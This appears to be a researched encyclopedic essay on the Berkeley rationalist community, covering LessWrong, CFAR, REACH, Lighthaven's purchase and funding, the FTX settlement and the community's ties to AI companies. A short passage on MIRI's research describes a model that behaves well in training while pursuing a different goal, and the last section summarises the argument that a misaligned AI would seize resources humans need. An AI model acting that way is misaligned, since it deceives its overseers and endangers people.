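# The Berkeley rationalist community and its AI safety hub

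## How readers of a blog became a community in Berkeley

The Berkeley rationalist community is a loose network of people, nonprofits, shared houses and events in and around Berkeley, California. It grew out of the readership of a few blogs about reasoning, above all the forum LessWrong. Its members try to think better by studying probability and cognitive bias, the systematic errors in human judgement. Many of them also believe that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone. Much of the early research and policy work to prevent this, known as AI safety, developed within the community. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good.

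### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

The community's oldest organisation predates the blogs. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He wanted at first to speed up the arrival of AI, but came to think that a machine far more intelligent than people might be dangerous. After the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, it turned to that danger, which most scientists were ignoring.

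In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a group blog, Overcoming Bias. *A brief history of LessWrong* describes its theme as how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky wrote long runs of daily essays, which readers came to call the Sequences. They cover common errors in human reasoning and rely on Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for how much new evidence should change one's confidence in a belief. In February 2009 he used the essays to start LessWrong, where registered readers could post as well as comment. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

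Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel set in J. K. Rowling's world, and directed its readers to LessWrong. In a 2013 survey of 1,636 LessWrong readers, a quarter had found the site through the story. LessWrong also introduced people to effective altruism. Of the effective altruists who answered a 2014 survey, 31% had first heard of the movement there, though by 2020 the share had dropped to 8.2%. The two groups overlapped only in part, with about 22% of the 3,060 people who answered a 2016 LessWrong survey calling themselves effective altruists.

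From about 2013, writers gradually left LessWrong for their own blogs, such as Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex. Activity on the site fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some users declared it dead. A new team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. By then, much of the community's life had moved offline. Readers elsewhere complained that in-person conversations had advanced well beyond anything on the blogs.

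### Why Berkeley

In 2011 the Singularity Institute worked out of four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It sold its name and its annual conference in December 2012, and a month later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2012 Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a MIRI spin-off that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. CFAR held about 60 workshops between 2012 and early 2020.

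The workshops drew people from other cities, and some of them later moved to the Bay Area. CFAR's impact report for 2017 compared alumni whose expected good to the world had increased, by CFAR's estimate, with alumni whose had not. In the first group, 29% had moved to the Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% in the second. These figures show that the workshops added to the local community, but they are weak evidence that moving made anyone more effective, since people who already planned to work on AI risk had the most reason to move.

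Jobs were the most obvious reason to move to Berkeley. MIRI and CFAR hired locally, and rationalists who could not get work at either could write software at nearby technology companies. Donors also lived nearby, including Peter Thiel, an investor who had helped fund MIRI's conferences. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, came in 2016 and left for Britain in 2019. Each arrival also meant that the next person to move had one more friend there. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written for newcomers, describes Berkeley as a city focused on technical AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), where effective altruists and rationalists overlap more than anywhere else.

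The concentration of rationalists in Berkeley hurt communities in other cities. The organiser Evan Gaensbauer recalled that rationalists in Vancouver came home from CFAR workshops dazzled and then grew dejected. He thought they had seen Berkeley only in its conference weeks, and that many had concluded a project anywhere else would never get money. In the same thread, collected under *All of stardust's Comments + Replies*, another participant wondered whether the inner circle in Berkeley was also using up what Berkeley's own community needed for future growth.

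No available figure reliably counts the people who settled there. The LessWrong surveys cover readers everywhere, and almost half of the 558 respondents to the 2023 survey lived in the United States. A Berkeley community centre logged about 300 different visitors over four months in 2018. *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, a discussion on the EA Forum, includes an estimate that 500 to 600 people passed through a shared office in Berkeley that opened in August 2021. Both Berkeley figures include travellers and leave out anyone who stayed at home. A fair guess is that a few hundred people were active at a time, but this is even less certain after 2020 because the Covid-19 pandemic led many to move away.

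### Living there

Much of the community's social life took place in group houses, which several unrelated adults share. For a while its centre was Ward Street, where one notice offered a three-bedroom house for $4,100 a month and asked for "rationalist-adjacent" tenants. Some residents saw group houses as a better way to raise children. In the discussion of *The Craft and the Community*, a LessWrong essay about building lasting communities, one parent blamed much of the misery of parenthood on the custom of each couple living alone and paying for all outside care. She expected that in a group house her husband could work full time and she could work part time without any day care. Her husband was planning a homeschooling centre in Berkeley for the babies then being born.

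Residents who had signed a lease would leave when living in the house no longer suited them, and those who remained had to find a new tenant or cover the rent. Some houses began to write a minimum stay into their agreements.

Some members are polyamorous, meaning that they have more than one partner with everyone's knowledge, and the community treats being open about this as ordinary. Partners, housemates and colleagues often come from the same few hundred people. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), a hostile essay, describes marriages and feuds as part of the organisations' structure. *Reflections on Berkeley REACH* (Spikes, 2018), a sympathetic account, describes similar overlap. Sarah Spikes lived in group houses that she had helped to find and fund, volunteered at CFAR workshops and worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a coordinating body for that movement. She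 then rented the ground floor of a rationalist group house called Event Horizon, which had earlier been the office of MIRI and CFAR and then a café where rationalists met. These overlapping ties make it easy to start projects, but they leave few neutral people when someone has a complaint.

Members of the community do not all think alike. Spikes, who built one of its main meeting places, had studied machine learning at Stanford. She wrote on the EA Forum that the people she had talked to at MIRI and CFAR had not persuaded her that AI was a serious danger, apart from deliberate or reckless misuse by humans. In the 2023 LessWrong survey, 32% of respondents chose "liberal" as their politics, 25% "libertarian" and 22% "social democratic". Respondents varied less in gender and race. Three quarters were cisgender men, and 79% were white.

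### Project Hufflepuff and REACH

By the mid-2010s, people who had moved to the Bay Area for the community were complaining that it was hard to find. Speakers at the Bay Area's 2014 winter ceremony made this their theme. They said that newcomers kept arriving, everyone wanted time with the same few well-connected people, and nearly everyone was lonely. They returned to the theme the next year.

Raymond Arnold, a web developer, had seen something similar in the New York group. Its members took on very ambitious projects in 2012, and two years later most of these were failing at the same time, with nobody in good enough shape to look after anyone else. In *Project Hufflepuff*, named after the Harry Potter house that stands for loyalty and hard work, Arnold (2017) argued that rationalists prized cleverness and ambition and neglected the skills that hold a group together. People got credit for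 starting projects but little for maintaining someone else's. Newcomers found the culture impenetrable. Many members sounded contemptuous to others, and a healthy habit of looking after one's own needs had gone so far that people ignored the burdens they put on those around them.

Readers added their own complaints. A Bay Area entrepreneur wrote that at least three people regularly asked newcomers for free translation, free websites or donations, and were less open about asking established members. Another reader blamed the jargon, including small examples such as "level up" for "improve".

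On April 28, 2017, about 40 people met in the common space of the MIRI and CFAR office for a Hufflepuff "unconference", a meeting whose participants set the agenda. They formed a welcoming committee and planned written house rules for events, practice groups for social skills and further meetings about every three months. Spikes volunteered to follow up with people who had promised to do things. She later reported that the welcoming committee had started work but that most of the other ideas had made less progress, partly because there was nowhere convenient to hold events. When Arnold introduced the collected posts in 2018, he stood by the diagnosis but replaced the community-wide project with a "Public Archipelago", in which separate groups would each set their own standards. His own group would expect reliability. The new plan was less ambitious than the original, but perhaps realistic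 for people so averse to being organised.

Spikes was the contact person for new arrivals, but she had little to offer them because the interesting conversations took place at private parties, and she couldn't invite strangers. When she suggested meeting first so that she could vouch for them, she rarely heard from them again. In February 2018 she started a weekly EA meetup at CFAR's office, where guests had to get past a gate, a door and a lift, any of which might be locked. In March she used her own money to rent the floor at Event Horizon for $4,500 a month and opened the Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH. *Humans need places*, an essay supporting her fundraising, compared REACH's role to that of a church or temple and said that women usually do this kind of work, without pay or public thanks.

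REACH held three to six events in a typical week. EA meetups drew 10 to 25 people and game days closer to 40, and by May travellers were filling its two guest rooms about three quarters of the time. REACH struggled for money from the start. CEA, which had employed Spikes until February, turned down her first funding application in April because the group had no track record and no clear measure of success. Small monthly pledges barely covered the rent, which the landlord raised to $6,000 in June.

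The appeal that followed set off an argument under *Last chance to fund the Berkeley REACH* that is a fair example of how rationalists disagree. Jan Kulveit, a visitor from the Prague community, agreed that people need places to meet but doubted that REACH was a sensible one. He wrote that it had come to represent the whole movement to outsiders, and that it looked expensive and short of cash. He suggested that it might be enough to pay someone to open the door at CFAR's office, or to run a café as a business, as in Moscow. He also asked why, if hundreds of people really wanted such a centre, they could not pay for it. Arnold replied that REACH was valuable because it removed small obstacles, and that two or three more events took place each week when nobody had to arrange a room. Staffing CFAR's door all day, he added, would itself cost about $40,000 a year. Kulveit also objected to Spikes's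 request that harsh criticism be made in private. She answered that public harshness hurt her, as she assumed it hurt most people.

With donors pledging more than $5,000 a month, Spikes signed a lease to the end of August 2019. Her log recorded 909 visits from late April to the end of August 2018, and she thought it missed at least a fifth of all visits. Kulveit came back and liked what he saw. Late in the year the grantmakers were persuaded too, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative awarded $24,000 for running costs and CEA $14,000 towards the rent. No published account of how REACH ended has come to light. The community's main gathering place today is Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley.

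### The Secular Solstice

Arnold's most lasting contribution, the Secular Solstice, is older than either project. He had been raised partly as a Catholic and wanted a holiday that fitted what he now believed. In December 2011 he and 19 friends tried one out in a New York apartment lit by oil lamps, plasma balls and toy lightsabers. Two years later, by Duncan's account, he turned it into a public show called *Brighter Than Today*, and groups elsewhere in North America, in Britain and in New Zealand have since held their own. *Secular Solstice Roundup 2025* (2025) describes a usual programme that moves from light to darkness and back. It opens with songs and speeches in praise of scientists and inventors, turns to death and danger, and finishes with hope for the future. Arnold once imagined the Solstice as a holiday for atheists in general, but it has stayed largely a rationalist one. He has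 written that the real Solstice is a gathering of family and close friends on the day itself, and that he created the big New York event to advertise it. Another writer quoted this remark and strongly disagreed.

On December 6, 2025, nearly 500 people filled the Freight, a music venue near the university, for the Bay Area ceremony. Hayden Royster, who attended for Interfaith America and Religion News Service, reports in *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists Grapple with AI Doomsday* that the guest list included researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, MIRI and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. There was a live band and a choir of 28, and the chandeliers dimmed a notch with each sombre piece. When the room was dark, Arnold sat on the edge of the stage and told the audience, "I don't think we're gonna make it." He had left the planning to others for years, but took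 charge again because he thought AI was moving so fast that this might be the last Solstice.

The lights then came up gradually. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, read C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay on living under the threat of nuclear war, adapted to be about AI. In this version, if AI is going to destroy us, it should find us working, teaching and playing with children. Yudkowsky stood up in the audience and said that "going insane because the world is ending is a skill issue." The evening closed with one of Arnold's songs, about people who leave the Earth and outlive the Sun.

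Views in the hall were more mixed than those in the programme. Anna Tchetchetkine, who works on policy at Google and helps to direct the choir, told Royster that she was less pessimistic than Arnold, though she found his fears plausible. In feedback afterwards, a small minority said the event had alienated or annoyed them, while others called it healing. Amanda Luce had worried beforehand that so much focus on AI would shut out newcomers, but on the walk to the party at Lighthaven she decided that the service had been meant for people like her. Arnold does not want to repeat it. He wrote to Royster that doing it once was important, but that he did not think it would be healthy to make AI pessimism the point of every Solstice.

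## How the hub recruits, houses and funds people

Most newcomers read the community's writing long before they meet anyone in it. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, described the usual path in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a late 2024 appeal to donors. He estimated that a LessWrong reader who becomes an active contributor usually spends three or four years talking to people in person first. During those years the reader may attend a workshop, join a research programme, get a desk in a shared office and find a job through someone there. A few wealthy donors have paid for much of this.

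### The rebuilt forum

MIRI stopped maintaining LessWrong's software around 2012, and Habryka blames much of the site's later decline on its failure to adapt to mobile phones. When he took over in 2017, he began writing new software from scratch. The new version opened to users late that year and replaced the old site in 2018. He also hired developers and moderators. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that by late 2024 most measures of activity were four to five times their 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak. About 4.2 million people visited in 2025. A year earlier, Habryka had guessed that 15–20% of new users came because ChatGPT or Claude recommended the site.

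Higher traffic does not show that the relaunch improved anyone's thinking. One reader, who was glad to support Lighthaven, suspected that LessWrong had drawn writers away from independent blogs. He also thought its voting system, which gives some users' votes more weight, encouraged groupthink.

In 2018 Habryka's team added the AI Alignment Forum, a part of LessWrong for technical research. Until then, a few researchers around MIRI and Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, had explained many of the field's ideas mainly in conversation. Habryka estimates that in 2017 an outsider needed more than 200 hours to learn the basics from public documents, if they could learn them at all, and that by 2020 the best posts had cut this to 20 or 30 hours. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out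 of 10.

### CFAR's workshops

For years the usual next step was a CFAR workshop, where a few dozen people spent four or five days learning techniques for making decisions, changing habits and handling disagreements. One of the best known is double crux. Each person looks for a crux, a belief of their own that would change their mind if it turned out to be wrong, rather than attacking the other's reasons. Suppose two managers disagree about whether their charity should hire someone. One favours hiring because she believes the charity is turning work away, and the other opposes it because he believes it isn't. They have found a double crux, and can check the records to settle it. If their cruxes don't match, they pick one and repeat the process on it. The method works less well when an opinion rests on many small considerations, because no single fact would change it.

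CFAR at first presented itself as neutral about which causes its students should work on. In December 2016 Anna Salamon, one of its founders, announced that CFAR would concentrate on AI safety. Some readers had valued its neutrality, and she wrote a second post about what they feared losing. Their worry was reasonable, because a teacher of reasoning who also wants students to reach a particular conclusion has a conflict of interest. The conflict is worse if the teacher hides that view.

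From 2018, CFAR and MIRI ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists, a series of workshops where programmers and mathematicians took CFAR classes and discussed how advanced AI might go wrong. MIRI also used the workshops to look for engineers to hire, so a participant could go from a first serious conversation about AI risk to a job application within months. The pandemic ended these workshops and CFAR's other regular ones. In 2025 CFAR announced a small-scale return to public teaching, with a pilot workshop in California that November and another near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

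### Research training and shared offices

People who want to do research now have a more direct route through MATS, which began in 2021 under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group. MATS pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about three months, pays participants a stipend and houses many of them in Berkeley. It planned its summer 2026 programme for 120 participants and 100 mentors, which would make it the largest so far. Its ties to the rationalists began with free office space from Lightcone. Lightcone Infrastructure also counts three MATS groups, with more than 100 participants in all, among Lighthaven's early guests. Many of the mentors work at AI companies, government institutes and universities, and people who work with MATS are not necessarily rationalists.

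The same caution applies to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded it in 2016 with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. Open Philanthropy funded the launch with a grant of about $5.6 million. Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, did research there, and people from the centre used an online meeting space that Lightcone built during the pandemic. But the centre is a university research group, and most of its professors and students came from academic computer science.

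Lightcone itself went into property after the lockdowns. LessWrong users had told its staff that they needed collaborators and detailed feedback more than new website features. In 2021 Lightcone opened the Lightcone Offices, which offered desks and support staff to people and organisations whose applications it accepted. That December it brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about AI alignment and meet researchers. Students from the visit went on to jobs at the UK AI Safety Institute, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere. With Redwood Research, Lightcone also founded a machine learning bootcamp, whose curriculum other programmes later copied. The bootcamp's results were more mixed by Habryka's standards, as he knows of several graduates who took jobs making AI more capable, or took safety jobs that he considers mostly for show at AI companies.

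Mixing beginners and established researchers on one floor also caused trouble, because the researchers felt overwhelmed whenever a programme was running and some of the beginners idolised them. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace announced in March 2023 that they would close the offices. Money was short by then, but they also doubted that helping the local AI safety community grow was doing more good than harm, since some of its members had helped speed up AI development. Habryka still had this doubt in late 2024, when he told donors that the harm done by the wider community was probably comparable to the good. Some readers welcomed the closure but thought the two men were far too gloomy about their effect on alignment research.

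Other offices took over the role. The largest is Constellation, also in Berkeley, which Redwood Research set up. It has long-term members, and its fellowships and visitor programmes bring in others for a few months. Lightcone Infrastructure designed many of Constellation's rooms in the first year and wrote its access-control software. Lightcone says it also holds about 1% of Constellation's "impact equity", a notional share of the credit for any good Constellation does. FAR Labs, a smaller office, adopted much the same model.

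### Buying Lighthaven

While the offices were still open, Lightcone started looking for a larger space. It chose the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel whose separate buildings around shared gardens would let beginners and researchers meet without getting in each other's way. The purchase closed on about November 4, 2022, for $16.5 million, paid from a $20 million loan. Press reports often give the loan amount as the value of the campus. The remaining $3.5 million of the loan went towards renovation, which cost about $6 million in all, after the builders found more water damage and mould than Habryka had expected. Most of the rest came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype.

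In *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*, a forum user reported that county records linked the purchase to a Singapore company that also appeared on a list of creditors of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Nobody replied, but Habryka has said elsewhere that the mortgage came from Tallinn. A Lightcone company owns the property, and Slimrock can take it if Lightcone fails to repay the loan. Habryka once wrote that a company of Tallinn's owned all the equity, by which he probably meant that the debt was as large as the property's value. He has put that value at $20 million, though a buyer who wanted an ordinary hotel might pay only $15 million. Tallinn is both Lightcone's lender and the main source of its largest institutional grants, and his loan costs Lightcone $1 million a year in interest.

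The campus opened to outside bookings in 2023 with seven buildings, one of them a guesthouse a block away. Lightcone Infrastructure quoted $100 to $250 per person per day for conferences and retreats, with large discounts or no charge for work it thought good for the world. For groups it knew well, Lightcone later set the price halfway between the most the organiser said they would pay and its own estimate of the extra cost of hosting the event. If the event would cost Lightcone $20,000 and the organiser would pay up to $40,000, the price would be $30,000. This method relies on organisers being honest, because anyone who understates their limit pays less.

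Habryka filled the grounds with small seating areas because he thinks that the best conversations have two to six people and that conversations held standing in a hallway draw a crowd. He hopes that some weekend visitors will come back for longer programmes and that a few will stay for years. A handful of researchers already work there permanently. Outside groups run most of the events, but Lightcone organised two itself in 2025. The first, LessOnline, is a conference for bloggers and drew more than 600 people. For the second, Inkhaven, 41 writers paid to spend November on the campus and publish a post every day.

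### The FTX claim

FTX went bankrupt a week after the hotel purchase closed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism and later went to prison for fraud. The bankruptcy estate, which recovers money for FTX's creditors, sued on May 13, 2024. The defendants were CFAR, two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation, according to the docket on PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024). CFAR was included because Lightcone was still legally one of its projects. The estate sought to recover "fraudulent transfers", a term for payments that creditors may reclaim even from someone who received them in good faith.

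The estate wanted almost $5 million, alleging that the money had helped pay for the hotel. Habryka disputed both the sum and its use, saying that Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it on the offices, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum before FTX failed. He said the other $1 million was a deposit on the hotel that FTX had paid to an escrow company, which holds money during a sale. It had never reached Lightcone, and FTX had gone bankrupt before anyone could arrange its return. His later statement that FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven is therefore true of the grants, but FTX did help with the purchase by paying the deposit, and it had encouraged Lightcone to expand.

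Critics on the EA Forum asked why Lightcone had not returned the money, and whether it had ignored the estate's letters in 2023. Habryka answered that the money was gone, and that he had left some letters unanswered on the advice of every lawyer he consulted, but had come to think this was a mistake. He said that the estate had rejected an early offer of several hundred thousand dollars without making a counter-offer. By late 2024 the two sides had settled for $1.7 million. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation provided that sum, partly as an advance on future gifts. Lightcone therefore receives only half of what SFF's process would otherwise award it from Tallinn, until the withheld half totals $1.29 million.

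### Who pays for it

The settlement came as Lightcone was losing its other big funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy got most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped accepting recommendations to fund Lightcone. According to Lightcone, Open Philanthropy was avoiding anything that might damage Moskovitz's reputation, and could now use Good Ventures money for almost no projects that helped build the rationalist community.

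This account comes from a disappointed applicant, but one of the grantmakers supports part of it. Eli Rose, who had assessed Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures had left the area before his team decided whether to renew its support. He did not know what his team would have decided, but he thought LessWrong had done a lot of good for AI safety. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, another Open Philanthropy grantmaker, lukeprog, complained that rationalists and effective altruists increasingly misunderstood what his team funded and why. A reader then asked whether his reply also covered Good Ventures, since it is easy to confuse with Open Philanthropy.

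That left SFF, which asks a changing panel of evaluators to judge applicants and combines their judgements using software that Lightcone helped to build. This system has distributed more than $100 million. About half of the evaluators have had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone, often because they are friends of its staff, and its awards are smaller as a result. Habryka also helps to run the Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker, so Lightcone has never applied there. Lightcone's budget fell from about $8 million a year to $3 million, and it now depends mainly on individual donors. In 2023 two cryptocurrency entrepreneurs, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, gave $1 million each.

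Lightcone's accounts for 2025 show what the donations paid for:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs, including $1.0M of interest | $3.6M |
| Lighthaven's income from clients | $3.2M |
| Gap to fill | $0.4M |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7M |
| Interest for 2024, paid late | $1.0M |
| **Total paid from donations** | **$3.1M** |

A year earlier Habryka had forecast that Lighthaven would break even in 2025, with costs and income both at $2.6 million. Income beat the forecast by $600,000, but costs exceeded it by $1 million. The gap includes about $300,000 of property tax, from which Lightcone has asked to be exempt. The late interest payment will not recur, so LessWrong is now the larger continuing expense.

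Some supporters think this expense is too high. One calculated that six core staff cost about $230,000 each and suggested halving their pay. Mikhail Samin, a former donor, argued in *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure* (2025) that running a website should not cost many hundreds of thousands of dollars. Habryka replied that even a skeleton staff would cost at least $300,000 a year. He believes LessWrong would slowly die without steady development, as it did before 2017.

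Lightcone said it needed $2 million to carry on as before in 2026. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to close the organisation and begin selling Lighthaven. The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* has shown $1,457,155, just over that minimum. The final total was probably higher, because some donors give by other routes. Habryka hoped that Anthropic's employees would soon become large donors to AI safety, but he admitted that Lightcone was an awkward choice to help them give their money away, because it is often hostile to AI companies.

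### Whom to host

Lighthaven depends on its clients, and Lightcone Infrastructure is not very selective about them. In the comments on its opening announcement, an employee wrote that Lightcone was mostly happy to do business with anyone, whatever their worldview. Shared values mattered mainly in deciding who got a discount.

In June 2024 this policy drew national attention after Lighthaven hosted Manifest, a conference about forecasting and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. A Guardian article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, reported that events at the venue brought startup founders and San Francisco politicians together with people linked to eugenics and scientific racism. Austin Chen, one of Manifest's organisers, answered critics in *Why so many racists at Manifest* (2024). He said he had looked for notable people with something interesting to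 say, and he stood by every speaker the organisers had invited. He found some of the political writer Richard Hanania's Twitter posts distasteful, but valued his longer essays and his support for prediction markets. Chen said he had personally chosen about 40 of the 60 special guests, so angry critics should blame him and not Lighthaven.

Quillette's *Enemies of Free Thought* (2024) called the Guardian's report shabby and described a harmless weekend with a mathematics lecture, a debate about AI and a night market for rare objects. That may be a fair picture of most sessions, but it does not answer the complaint about the guests. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, written by an attendee, said the Guardian had been unfair to some people, including the economist Robin Hanson, and found no strong evidence of wrongdoing by Lightcone. But it agreed that the conference had given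 a platform to many people who should not have had one.

Donors who fear AI had a different objection. Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Samin wrote that when he asked about it, Habryka said he would also let AI companies use the venue to recruit people to make AI more powerful, perhaps at a higher price. Samin and some of his friends regretted their donations because they had thought they were funding a place that helped humanity survive, which is roughly how Lighthaven's website describes it.

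Habryka replied that the account was technically true but left out how high the price might be. He said he might charge three or four times the usual cost or more, enough to cover a large part of Lightcone's expenses for months, and that at some price the company would lose more than it gained. A reader pointed out that a company would agree only if it expected to benefit. Another recalled an earlier comment in which Habryka had not hinted at a high price. Habryka also said that many of Samin's other claims were false and that the post felt like retaliation for a separate quarrel about keeping secrets. Samin denied this and says Lightcone has since banned him from Lighthaven.

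## What influence the hub has had, and whether it is too insular

Lightcone tells donors that some of the most important people in AI read LessWrong or use ideas that started there. The hub may have influenced which careers people choose, how researchers think about AI, and what companies and governments do. The best data is on careers, because Open Philanthropy twice surveyed the kind of people it wanted more of.

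### Careers

In autumn 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people whose work it thought especially valuable for humanity's long-term future, and 217 replied. They first listed whatever had most increased the good they expected to do, then rated 34 organisations, writers and meeting places. "Helped a lot" earned 10 points, "helped" 3 and "slightly helped" 1, and reports of harm subtracted points on the same scale. Open Philanthropy gave extra weight to answers from the people whose careers it thought most valuable.

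Yudkowsky's writing was in the top group on most measures, along with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, local and student EA groups, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. CFAR and LessWrong were in a second group, which did as well as the first on some measures and much worse on others. Some of these rankings depended on only a few people's answers. For example, CFAR came fourth in one ranking based on unprompted answers, though fewer than 16 people had named it.

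About 350 people answered a second survey in 2023. Some of its results, rounded to the nearest five, were:

| Influence | Times named in a respondent's top four |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| EA conferences | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
| Other writing on LessWrong | 40 |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 |

Eli Rose, who ran the 2020 survey, warned that it mostly recorded success stories. People the community had driven away were unlikely to be invited. He has since said that he doubts the method measures harm well, and that people might have had the same useful discussions on another platform. Respondents also knew that Open Philanthropy, a possible future funder, could see their names. Even so, they gave negative answers about rationalist organisations and writings more often than about other organisations and writings. The surveys are good evidence that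 the hub helped dozens of people into this work, but they can't show how many it put off.

### Ideas

One LessWrong commenter guessed that about half of all thinking on AI alignment took place at MIRI until about 2018. MIRI's work in that period included Jessica Taylor's paper on "quantilizers". An AI system that always takes the highest-scoring action may choose an extreme one that its designers would hate. A quantilizer instead chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of the actions a person might ordinarily take. MIRI also supported *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described how a model could behave well in training while pursuing a different goal. Anthropic, where Hubinger now works, has since tested real language models for this kind of deception.

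Some of the ideas came from people without institutional backing. On LessWrong, a pseudonymous blogger published the "logit lens," a way to see which word a language model would produce if its calculation stopped partway through. A LessWrong user recalled watching David Bau, a professor who studies the inner workings of AI models, teach the method to students directly from the original post.

The community's main worry has spread less well in academic journals and conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 35% were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and almost none dealt with catastrophic risks. Perhaps most academics took up the technical problems without sharing the fear behind them. But the count leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where much of the writing about catastrophe appears.

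### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The community's links to AI companies go back to DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with Thiel, who invested. Shane Legg, a co-founder, was an early LessWrong poster. Tallinn also invested in DeepMind.

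Hagey also describes Thiel and Sam Altman discussing DeepMind's progress before Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015. In a 2023 tweet reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many of them in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, headed by Holden Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

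The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first $124 million funding round, and Moskovitz also invested. Two of the largest funders of AI safety in Berkeley therefore owned shares in a company that the field was supposed to watch.

In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure went further and said that LessWrong's ideas had clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Lightcone has an interest in this claim, and the examples behind it vary in strength. Legg has credited Yudkowsky directly. The evidence that LessWrong influenced Elon Musk, who founded xAI, is partly that he read *Superintelligence*, a book by Bostrom that drew on LessWrong. Sutskever had left OpenAI months before the appeal. None of the examples shows that these leaders made safer decisions because of what they had read.

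There is less evidence about the hub's influence on governments. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare Britain's 2023 AI summit, said the risks that people in China wanted to discuss were very similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He added that he didn't know how much of this was cause and effect.

Many rationalists regret the part their community played in starting these companies. Altman began his tweet by saying that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, which was partly a jibe at a critic. But Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival". A writer on the EA Forum argued that, if Yudkowsky is right, the harm from even a small share in making AI safety popular may outweigh all the good the movement has done.

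Defenders reply that someone would have built advanced AI anyway. One commenter thought it much better for DeepMind and OpenAI to lead than a financial firm, or a big technology company with no interest in the danger. The technical history supports the first point, since Google researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and the basic learning methods came from universities. Still, the introductions and early money probably brought in more competitors sooner. Defenders also assume that founders who worried about the danger have acted more carefully than others would have, and there is no good way to check that.

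### From research to public warnings

MIRI spent years on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should behave, while other researchers made rapid progress by training ever larger neural networks. Habryka says one of LessWrong's worst predictions was that neural networks were unpromising. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that its main research programme had largely failed. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

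The best-known product of the new strategy is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They argue that developers train AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and so can't choose exactly what goals a system will end up with. They say a system much more capable than people, with even slightly different goals, would have reason to take the resources people need to live, and that humanity would not get a second try. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Lightcone, which worked on its website and marketing, guesses that it deserves about 7% of the credit. Critics mostly object to the argument's certainty. They say imprecise training may still produce systems close enough to what people want that they can help make their successors safer.

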